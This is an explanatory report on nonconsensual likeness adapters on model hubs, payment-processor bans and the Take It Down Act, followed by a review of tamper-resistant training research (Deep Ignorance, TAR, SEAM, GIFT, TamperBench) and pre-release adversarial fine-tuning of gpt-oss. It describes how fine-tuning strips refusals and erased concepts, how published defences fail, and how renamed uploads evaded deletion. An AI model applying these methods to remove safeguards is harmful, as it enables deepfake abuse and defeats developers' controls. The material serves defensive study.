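The share of Civitai's pictures that Wagner and Cetinic class as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Their breakdown by gender counts everything above the mildest of Civitai's five ratings. If the 80% follows the same rule, it includes pictures of people in revealing clothes. The figure also covers drawn and imaginary characters. Neither study generated pictures with the likeness adapters (Hawkins and colleagues chose not to for ethical reasons), so nobody knows how many of the 15 million downloads led to an intimate deepfake.

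Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 derivatives of the Stable Diffusion and Flux model families, leaving out those that few people had downloaded. Black Forest Labs, founded by Rombach, Esser and other former Stability AI researchers, released Flux in August 2024. About 96% of the labelled models depicting real people depicted women.

| Base model family | Derivatives depicting real people, Hugging Face | Derivatives depicting real people, Civitai |
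|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The hub clearly mattered, but so did the base model, since Flux had the higher share of adapters depicting real people on both sites. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to Flux's better pictures and cheaper fine-tuning. Flux was also new, and people adapting models in 2024 may have had different interests from those who adapted Stable Diffusion in 2022. In the sample, 44% of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai in December 2024 depicted real people.

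### Payment companies and the ban of May 2025

Civitai's suppliers had objected before. After an investigation by 404 Media, Civitai added a filter to its online generator that blocked sexual pictures of some celebrities but not others, and the cloud provider OctoML stopped doing business with the company.

Card payment processors had more influence, because Civitai sold Buzz for real money. Under pressure from them, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content in spring 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site also stopped people from earning money on likenesses of real people and made such content harder to find.

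On 22 May 2025 Civitai went further, announcing in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and picture based on a real person, famous or private, however innocent the content. Civitai said that it had to do this within the week to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law on intimate images that President Trump had signed three days earlier. Pressure from the payment companies is the more convincing explanation, because their deadline was days away, whereas the American law gave platforms a year to prepare and probably does not cover adapters.

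404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported, from Wagner and Cetinic's data, that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Payment companies had brought this about within weeks, after two and a half years of complaints and press coverage had failed to. But they are poor regulators, because nobody can appeal their decisions and they have little reason to distinguish an intimate deepfake from political satire. The deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin. Their influence also depends on how a hub earns its money. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described a second image-model hub that "temporarily" restricted sexual and celebrity models under the same pressure. Hugging Face, which is worth several billion dollars and has investors such as Google and Amazon, did not publicly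 report any such pressure.

### The move to Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before deletion. Users had begun organising an archive earlier in May, and hundreds joined a chat group to copy models to Hugging Face, using software that uploaded them in batches. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the models there. The people who copied them had given them meaningless names, so a moderator could not tell from a model's page that it depicted anyone, let alone whom.

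A reporter's search found surviving copies of about a tenth of the adapters Civitai deleted, so the ban did remove many likeness adapters from easy reach. But that count is only a minimum. People who build archives also tend to save popular files first, so the surviving tenth may account for much more than a tenth of past use.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. When the news site Transformer sent it links to particular models that month, Hugging Face deleted only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It is unclear which of its rules applied. Hawkins and colleagues quote a Hugging Face policy against content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, which would cover nearly every likeness adapter. 404 Media found that the policy banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly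 forbid likeness adapters. The wording may have changed between the two accounts.

Hugging Face could have found many of the copies without inspecting them. Civitai identifies every file by a hash, and Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a list of the deleted models with their hashes. Checking uploads against that list would have caught every unaltered copy, even if it had been renamed. People uploaded thousands of models in batches, which suggests that few of the uploaders altered the files.

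Copies kept models available after Hugging Face or Civitai had deleted the originals. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, published in early 2026, Cui, Wu and Zhang followed a large anonymous message board for 41 days. Users there post photographs, often of people they know, and ask strangers to make sexual images from them. The researchers collected 4,216 working links to models that users had shared, including 1,451 to models their publishers described as sexual. Nearly 99% of those sexual models came through a single archive, which the researchers do not name. Of the models shared on the archive, 99.6% had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original hub had deleted 63.0% at least once, but people could still download them.

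Those percentages come from a single archive built to preserve deleted models, so they can't show what share of all deleted adapters survives. They show that a determined user could still get round the ban nine months later. Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should focus on stopping harmful models before publication. For likeness adapters, that would mean asking uploaders for proof of consent, as Hawkins and colleagues also suggest. Such proof may be hard to check. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, four people who requested models said the models were of themselves or a spouse, one of them only after other users had objected, and nobody could verify these claims.

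### What the Take It Down Act covers

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is a photograph or a realistic AI fake. It also requires websites and apps that host users' content to accept removal requests (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2025, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*). Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces these removal requirements.

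Neither part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act clearly covers a model file. The law firm Proskauer describes the platform's duty as removing "depictions", and Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* notes that the Act regulates visual content. An adapter on its own displays no image, so a woman who finds one made from her photographs probably cannot use the Act to remove it, though she can use the Act to remove an explicit sample picture beside it. Civitai's rules already forbade such pictures, so there was often none to remove.

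No court appears to have accepted the argument that an adapter built to reproduce one woman naked is itself an image in compressed form, and courts tend to read criminal statutes narrowly. Britain's new offence of making a model to generate child abuse images applies to the model itself, but it does not cover deepfakes of adults.

Online generators are closer to what the Act regulates. Traverse Legal advises any company whose users can create, store or share intimate images through its service to check whether the Act applies to it. But a generator that shows an image only to the user who requested it may not have published it, and the victim can't send a removal request for an image she has never seen. The Act imposes no duties on a base model's developer unless the developer also runs a platform.

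### When no adapter is needed

Deleting likeness adapters mainly helps people who have many pictures online. Of the 24,105 sexual images and videos in the material Cui and colleagues collected, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. This figure is approximate because the software that sorted the targets was right in 88 of 100 test cases. Users no longer need to train anything on the victim to make such a picture, since an image editor or video generator can work from one photograph. Consistent with this explanation, SDXL, the base of many celebrity adapters, accounted for 36.4% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people.

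By 2026 the main complaint about Hugging Face was about editing tools of this kind. The site lets users publish Spaces, small apps that run a model in the browser. It had 1.5 million of them by July 2026, according to AI Forensics (2026), a European non-profit. The group tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces with a plain request to undress a woman, and seven complied. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) adds that Google's and OpenAI's mainstream tools refuse such requests.

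AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces to see what visitors would ask for. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% of the requests were sexual, and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. About 6.7% targeted a minor. The people who found these Spaces may not be typical of Hugging Face's users, most of whom have nothing to do with image editing. The group's audit of nearly 500 other Spaces avoids that problem. Only 3% showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked the prompts or photographs that users submitted.

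Hugging Face has fewer excuses here than it had with disguised adapters, because the Spaces run on its own service. It can require a filter before a tool goes online, much as a company with a closed model can. Politicians reacted within days. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a senator's letter to Hugging Face's chief executive about the missing safeguards. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's commissioner for children referred the company to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service.

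An EU ban on AI systems that generate intimate deepfakes took effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It is too early to say how the ban will affect hubs. Two months earlier, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) had urged the EU in *Targeted and Ignored* to make the rules cover the misuse of open-weight models too. They also noted that EU law, unlike American and British law, still sets no fixed deadline for removing an image.

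### What the original developers did

No original developer is publicly known to have asked a hub to delete a likeness adapter, sued the person who made one, or given hubs a list of abusive derivatives. Developers may have made requests privately, but Civitai attributed its 2025 ban on likenesses to payment companies and new laws, not to Stability AI or Black Forest Labs.

Developers do approach hubs when their own interests are at stake. Stability AI, for example, asked Hugging Face to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 over intellectual property. Licence terms can also prompt a hub to act quickly. In 2024 Civitai suspended every model based on Stable Diffusion 3 because it feared that Stability AI's licence claimed rights over derivatives and even over models trained on their pictures, according to Landian News' *Civitai Halts All Stable Diffusion 3 Model Releases Amid Copyright Concerns*. The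 suspension was unrelated to abuse, but it showed that a hub could withdraw all the derivatives of one base model at once.

The closest thing to enforcement against sexual content came in July 2025. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibited intimate deepfakes and other sexually explicit content, including for people who run the weights on their own machines. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would remove fewer than 6,000 adult images and disable 563 derivatives in its online generator.

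The derivatives remained available for download, however, and according to Civitai, few people had ever used them in the generator. The change did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, possibly because both had been released under earlier licences. Modifiers had built tens of thousands of sexual derivatives on those two versions. The new policy's stated penalty is suspending or ending a violator's access to the company's products, which has little effect on someone who already has the file.

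Developers could have done more with modest effort. Hawkins and colleagues worked from public data, so Black Forest Labs could have run the same search for Flux and seen by the end of 2024 that a large share of its adapters were made to depict real people. It could then have reported the adapters to both hubs, named the most prolific uploaders, and shared the hashes so that other sites could block copies. Developers' usual excuse, that they cannot know what modifiers do, is weak when modifiers publish their work under the base model's name and stronger when adapters are private or have disguised names.

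Hawkins and colleagues also suggest watermarks that would identify the base model used to make an abusive picture, though they concede that someone running a model locally may be able to remove them. A watermark would help investigators, and perhaps a victim looking for someone to sue, but it would not stop anyone from making the picture. Reporting adapters would not help a woman whose colleague edits a single holiday photograph of her on a home computer, because there is no adapter of her to report, and the original developer could protect her only before releasing the model.

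## Deep Ignorance and tamper-resistant training: can a base model resist harmful fine-tuning?

A licence or a separate safety filter cannot restrain someone with a private copy of a model. To keep working after release, a safeguard has to be part of the weights and survive further training, a property researchers call tamper resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could easily achieve perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would then be useless. Developers want a model that is hard to train for harm and easy to adapt for anything else.

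Ordinary safety training offers little resistance to harmful fine-tuning. Late in training, developers usually show a language model examples of refusals to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) reports that researchers undid this training in GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. One explanation is that late training suppresses an ability without removing it, so a little more training brings it back.

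Researchers usually measure resistance in training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training software adjusts the weights once. Most experiments so far concern language models and dangerous scientific knowledge, so their results apply to sexual images only by analogy.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model is harder to teach a dangerous subject if its earlier training data left that subject out. Researchers from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some models, they removed text about dangerous biology from the data. As a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of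 questions on related subjects such as virology.

The filter has two stages. A simple program first searches each document for technical terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 91% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept without further checks. A small classifier can then read the rest and decide which to drop. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. For the main phase of training, the team dropped everything the first stage flagged, about 8% of the documents, so the models also missed a good deal of harmless science.

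Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

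The team then attacked its own models by training them on the kind of text it had withheld. The attacks ran to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards the team could add after pretraining.

The filtered models also gained no dangerous knowledge when the team trained them further on Wikipedia articles. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the competing safeguards, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. This matters for responsibility because someone who modifies a model without bad intentions can remove a fragile safeguard without noticing.

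Filtering failed when someone supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. The team prepared 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well if the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking helped, and combining it with filtering defended against more attacks than either method alone, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried. With text, the damage may be limited, since a person who has found the right paper can also read it. The problem is more serious for image editors because they take the victim's photograph as input, so keeping her pictures out of the training data doesn't protect her.

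O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, then mixed the altered versions into the training data. This added little protection and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the models still learned from the false documents how such questions work.

In absolute terms, 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run several thousand. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

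That obstacle hardly exists for sexual images, because pornography is abundant and a few dozen photographs are enough to train a likeness adapter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. It works less well for general tendencies such as toxic language, where other researchers found that filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

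Nudity doesn't fit neatly into either category. A model that has never seen a naked body lacks specific visual information, but it can learn much of it from images of swimmers, sculptures and medical drawings. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered image model to produce sexual content, and that nobody yet fully understands how filtering affects such models' resistance to fine-tuning. The history of Stable Diffusion 2 suggests that a strict filter discourages people from fine-tuning a model for sexual content, but it doesn't show how many more fine-tuning steps the filter makes necessary.

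*Deep Ignorance* is still the most useful of these experiments for a court looking for a reasonable alternative design. It describes a precaution that adds less than 1% to computing costs, does not measurably reduce general ability, and works best when the original developer applies it before training, which modifiers cannot do themselves. A language model developer would struggle to argue that such a filter is impractical, though it could fairly reply that filters do not always work. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, one applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

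A developer of an image model has a better defence, because a strict filter against nudity can make the model worse at drawing people. And an experiment from August 2025 cannot establish what Stability AI should have known three years earlier, but filtering was not new in 2022, since OpenAI had already used it for DALL-E 2.

### Rehearsing the attack

Filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of training. A developer with a finished model needs something else, and Tamirisa and colleagues offered a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It rehearses attacks on the model and corrects the weights after each one:

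1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by training it to produce nonsense on a dangerous subject.
2. In the inner loop, software fine-tunes the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. The software measures how much of the safeguard has survived in the attacked version.
4. In the outer loop, it goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping the model's performance on ordinary text.
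5. It repeats the cycle with different simulated attacks, 750 times in the main experiments.

A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

L_TR is small when the model is still useless for the dangerous subject after an attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_retain is small when the model, before any attack, handles ordinary text as well as it did at the start. L_retain is the sum of the usual prediction error and a penalty for changes in the model's internal activity. The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness, and in the biology experiment λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1.

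Calculating exactly how a small change in the original weights θ affects the model 64 steps later would take an enormous amount of computation. TAR approximates this by treating the attack as a fixed shift away from θ. It calculates the correction at the shifted weights and applies it directly to θ.

The choice of L_TR was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for large attacker errors, it learned to make the errors very large in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. They had more success rewarding entropy, which is highest when the attacked model gives every possible next word the same probability. After enough training with this reward, the simulated attacker made no progress at any point in its run.

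They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, against up to 26 attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; random guessing would score 25%.

| Dangerous subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
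| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After the attacks, the biology score recovered to 61.3% with the best competing method but was only 35.2% with TAR, a large improvement. TAR's protection was weaker against some attacks that differed from those simulated in training. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge from being recovered. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

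Tamirisa and colleagues argue that American tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a developer whose model is easy to customise for serious harm may fall short of that standard. The argument is plausible, but their own method, TAR, doesn't make a strong case for it. TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and few courts would call a design reasonable if it made the product noticeably worse for every legitimate user. The experiment did weaken the claim, which some researchers believed at the time, that tamper resistance is impossible.

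### Making harmful training ruin the model

SEAM, a method by Wang and colleagues, lets the attacker train the model but arranges the weights so that harmful training damages the model's other abilities. It relies on gradients, where the gradient for a set of examples is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the model's error fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

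If g_a is the gradient on harmful examples and g_b is the gradient on ordinary examples, an attacker's step of size η changes the weights by −η·g_a. To a first approximation, this changes the error on ordinary examples by −η(g_a · g_b). As the model learns harmful tasks, it therefore gets better at ordinary ones if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes g_a · g_b positive, and worse if they point in opposite directions, which makes it negative.

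SEAM therefore trains the model to make the gradients oppose each other. Its full loss has three parts:

L = L_ul + α·L_up + β·L_sd

L_sd measures how similar the directions of g_a and g_b are, from 1 (same) to −1 (opposite). L_ul pushes the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and does more damage to the model along the way. L_up teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps the rest of the training stable. Minimising L_sd exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

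Before an attack, the protection lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. The protected model learned harmless new tasks about as well as the original. It also remained usable after further training on harmless requests that sound sensitive, which might have triggered a crude self-destruct mechanism.

Wang and colleagues then trained the model on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. Mild attacks achieved little. The most intensive attack reduced the model's general score to below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests, and made its answers uninformative. The protection also held when harmful examples were mixed into ordinary data. With 20% harmful data, the harmfulness score reached 76.6% for an undefended model and 9.5% for the protected one.

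If these results hold up, a developer could hardly object that SEAM is too burdensome. But 250 steps is a fortieth of the number the *Deep Ignorance* models faced. Wang and colleagues tried some attacks adapted to their method, and they call for more work on attackers who try to preserve the model's general abilities. They have not tested very large models. For now, developers have good reason to run their own experiments with SEAM, but the existing evidence is a weak basis for blaming a developer that didn't adopt it.

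### Removing a concept from an image model

Image models are closer to the harm at issue. The usual method for them is concept erasure, in which a developer adjusts a finished model so that it no longer draws a certain thing, such as a painter's style or a naked body. Erasure tends to be easy to undo. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) started with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from which an established method had erased Van Gogh's style, and retrained it on 20 pictures in that style. The style returned within 100 training steps. With a stronger method, IMMA, the retrained model continued to produce noise, but IMMA also damaged the model's ability to draw unrelated things.

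GIFT tries to avoid that damage by alternating between two kinds of training. Image generators like Stable Diffusion learn by predicting the noise that software has added to a picture. In one kind of step, GIFT trains the model in this normal way on safe pictures. In the other, it uses pictures of the unwanted concept and minimises

L_immunize = L_max + β·L_noise

L_max is the negative of the usual prediction error, so minimising it makes the model worse at generating the concept. L_noise pushes the model's internal response to pictures of the concept towards random noise. Abdalla and colleagues argue that L_max alone is not enough, because a model can produce bad pictures while still holding information about the concept that an attacker could recover. They change only the layers through which the written prompt influences the picture.

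In the Van Gogh test, GIFT blocked the style completely for about 600 steps. After that, the model began to copy its training pictures but still could not paint a cat in the style on request. For sexual content, the team used 40 pornographic pictures, 20 to build the defence and 20 for the attack, and checked the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. Even at 2,500, requests for sexual content produced noise or failed pictures, while the model could still learn a harmless new subject. An extra round of training on a harmless prompt improved both results, but the team has not yet investigated why.

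Kamachee and colleagues summarise this as resistance to "up to 2,500 steps" of sexual fine-tuning. The test ended at 2,500 steps, so the model might have given way soon afterwards or lasted much longer. More importantly, the attacker had only 20 pictures. People who make pornographic fine-tunes can use thousands, and a larger, more varied set might overcome the model's resistance. The experiments also dealt with one concept at a time, and Abdalla and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee full immunity.

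GIFT is also difficult to use against CSAM because it requires examples of the content it is meant to block, and a developer cannot lawfully collect abuse images for this purpose. The developer would have to remove sexual content in general and hope that this also prevents the sexual depiction of children, which is roughly what Stability AI tried to do by filtering.

Even so, this is the most relevant evidence for a developer of image models. Each experiment ran on a single graphics card, so even a small company could afford to try the method before a release. It would achieve little for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the unprotected original is already in circulation. A developer about to release a better model can't give that reason for not trying it. If the developer tested the method and found that the protection failed or spoiled the model, the record of that test would still be evidence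 of care.

### Testing the defences against each other

Researchers who develop a defence choose the attacks they test it against, and they have little incentive to find one that breaks it. *Open Technical Problems* (journal version, March 2026) notes that papers on new defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test such defences, the best resist only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Those that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable or fluent.

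Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built a common test for language models. They subjected 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering, from harmless further training to deliberate removal of safeguards. For each pairing of model and attack, software tried 40 settings and kept the result with the highest harm score, which measures from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly the model answers dangerous requests. It considered only results that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, to exclude models so damaged that they agree to any request but can't give a useful answer.

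At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, and every model's worst-case harm score was above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with a published defence already built in. TAR did best of these, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. But its general knowledge score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format.

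Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences into three models themselves, using the settings their inventors recommended. The ranking, by average harm after deliberate attacks, was discouraging:

- TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of the three models and had no effect on the other two.
- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models for which the paper gives this comparison.
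- CTRL and T-Vaccine left harm at 0.70 or more on the two Llama models, while cutting general knowledge from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10.

The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After the team tuned Booster for this situation, it cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Defences like these may protect against accidents and half-hearted attempts. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration the team tried still scored at least 0.82. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights suggest that size doesn't help.

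*TamperBench* covers neither data filtering nor SEAM, so it doesn't refute the most encouraging results. It does cover SDD, which Wang and colleagues list among the methods related to theirs because it degrades a model's answers during harmful training. SDD did poorly, which is a reason to be cautious about SEAM until someone tests it the same way. The models from *Deep Ignorance* are public, so other researchers can attack them too. It would help if some of those researchers were new to the subject, because Stephen Casper, who shares first authorship of *Deep Ignorance*, is also an author of *TamperBench*, *Open Technical Problems* and *Video Deepfake Abuse*.

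For a developer's duty of care, the benchmark matters more as a testing tool than as a ranking. After its publication, a developer could not safely rely on an inventor's claim that a defence survives a given number of fine-tuning steps. It would have to test its own model, and the software for testing language models is free. *Open Technical Problems* identified only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Image and video developers have no equivalent benchmark, but they can fine-tune their model on lawful adult material and see how quickly it learns. Even without a working defence, a developer that finds its model easy to corrupt can delay the release, filter the training data more strictly or keep the weights private.

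### Raising the cost and preventing misuse

*Open Technical Problems* concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defence can only make harmful training more difficult, and whether that protects anyone depends on what the attacker lacks. Computing power is rarely the obstacle, since even an attack of several thousand training steps may cost only tens of dollars. Data may be an obstacle for someone who wants a weapon, but not for someone who wants pornography. Casual abusers mostly lack skill and patience, so a modest hurdle may stop them from training a model themselves.

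Most people who want a harmful model don't need to overcome a safeguard themselves, because one skilled modifier can do it and upload the result. Users had downloaded the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai more than 400 times each on average. If a defence makes training ten times as expensive, only the modifier pays the extra cost, and only once. Tamper resistance therefore protects victims best when hubs also remove the models whose safeguards have been overcome. Otherwise, it mainly delays harmful derivatives, reduces their number and perhaps lowers their quality, which still spares some people.

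A legal duty to prevent all misuse would amount to a ban on releasing capable image models with open weights, because no known method could satisfy it. Developers could still release open weights under a duty to take reasonable precautions. The experiments so far support filtering the training data and testing the model under hostile fine-tuning as precautions, but they don't yet support requiring any particular form of tamper-resistant training.

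In a lawsuit, the developer's best argument would be that a determined modifier would have got past the precaution anyway. That may well be true of the person who harmed a particular victim, and step counts can't show otherwise. The argument is weaker against a regulator, who can point to the casual abusers the precaution would have stopped and doesn't have to identify any of them.

An Arkansas law of April 2025, which Kamachee and colleagues quote, avoids part of this problem. It lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". The quoted passage does not require proof that a safeguard would have stopped the image. It also does not make clear whether the law covers a base model's developer when the image came from someone else's fine-tune.

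## gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro: what developers test, remove and promise before releasing weights

Before OpenAI released its open-weight language model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Both companies were worried about weapons and hacking, not intimate deepfakes, but their experience shows how much a developer can learn and do about harmful derivatives before outsiders make any.

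### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm

Developers of open-weight language models usually report how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away or teach the model more about a dangerous subject. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore states that a rigorous assessment should cover the changes an attacker could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

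Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, used the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused requests, and others that they also trained in biology or hacking. OpenAI's safety policy covers a third danger, AI that improves itself, but the team left it out because the model was not close to a worrying level.

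The team mainly wanted to know whether any version would reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, this means giving a novice real help in creating a known biological threat. Nobody could test that directly, so the team used substitutes, such as questions about practical laboratory knowledge and exercises in spotting errors in procedures. For hacking, they used competition puzzles and simulated computer networks. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below "High", and in biology also with those of three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

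Fine-tuning raised the biology scores considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. But the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of the four main tests, by a single point, and remained worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. Training in hacking made little difference. gpt-oss had never refused those tasks, and its failures came mostly from poor use of time and tools. No model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints.

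OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues expected the release to add little risk. They write that these findings contributed to the decision to release the model. They admit that a better-equipped attacker might get further, for instance by restoring documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates gpt-oss's relative danger, because the team fine-tuned only its own model.

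OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method, including METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. Recommendations also had to be feasible within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't check whether the published scores justify the verdict.

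METR also mentions a case the tests do not cover, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights for others to develop further. For image models, this would be a serious omission because people widely share ready-made derivatives.

A similar test of an image generator would probably make release harder to justify. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below a danger threshold and added little to what was already available. Open-weight image models passed any sensible threshold for intimate deepfakes years ago, so a developer releasing a new one could use only the second argument. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying on that argument alone.

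### What Moonshot removed

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced the precaution together with the model, which has about 3 trillion weights. Removing the cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

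The removal therefore doubled the model's shortfall from a perfect score, from 9.5 to 19 points. But without it, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than Kimi K3, and the removal took back only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Moonshot made the model less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, but someone who wanted a free hacking tool was still much better off after the release than before it.

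One likely reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises "major advances in coding", and a model that understands software well can also find its flaws. Timing may be another reason. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers that Moonshot built the model on the same base as Kimi K3 and changed mainly the later stages of training. If so, the removal did not affect what the base had already learned. By contrast, *Deep Ignorance* got its strong results by filtering the data before the first stage.

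Early filtering can also fail if it removes too little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some dangerous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests. A model trained on half of a large collection of biology texts may still learn most of the information in it.

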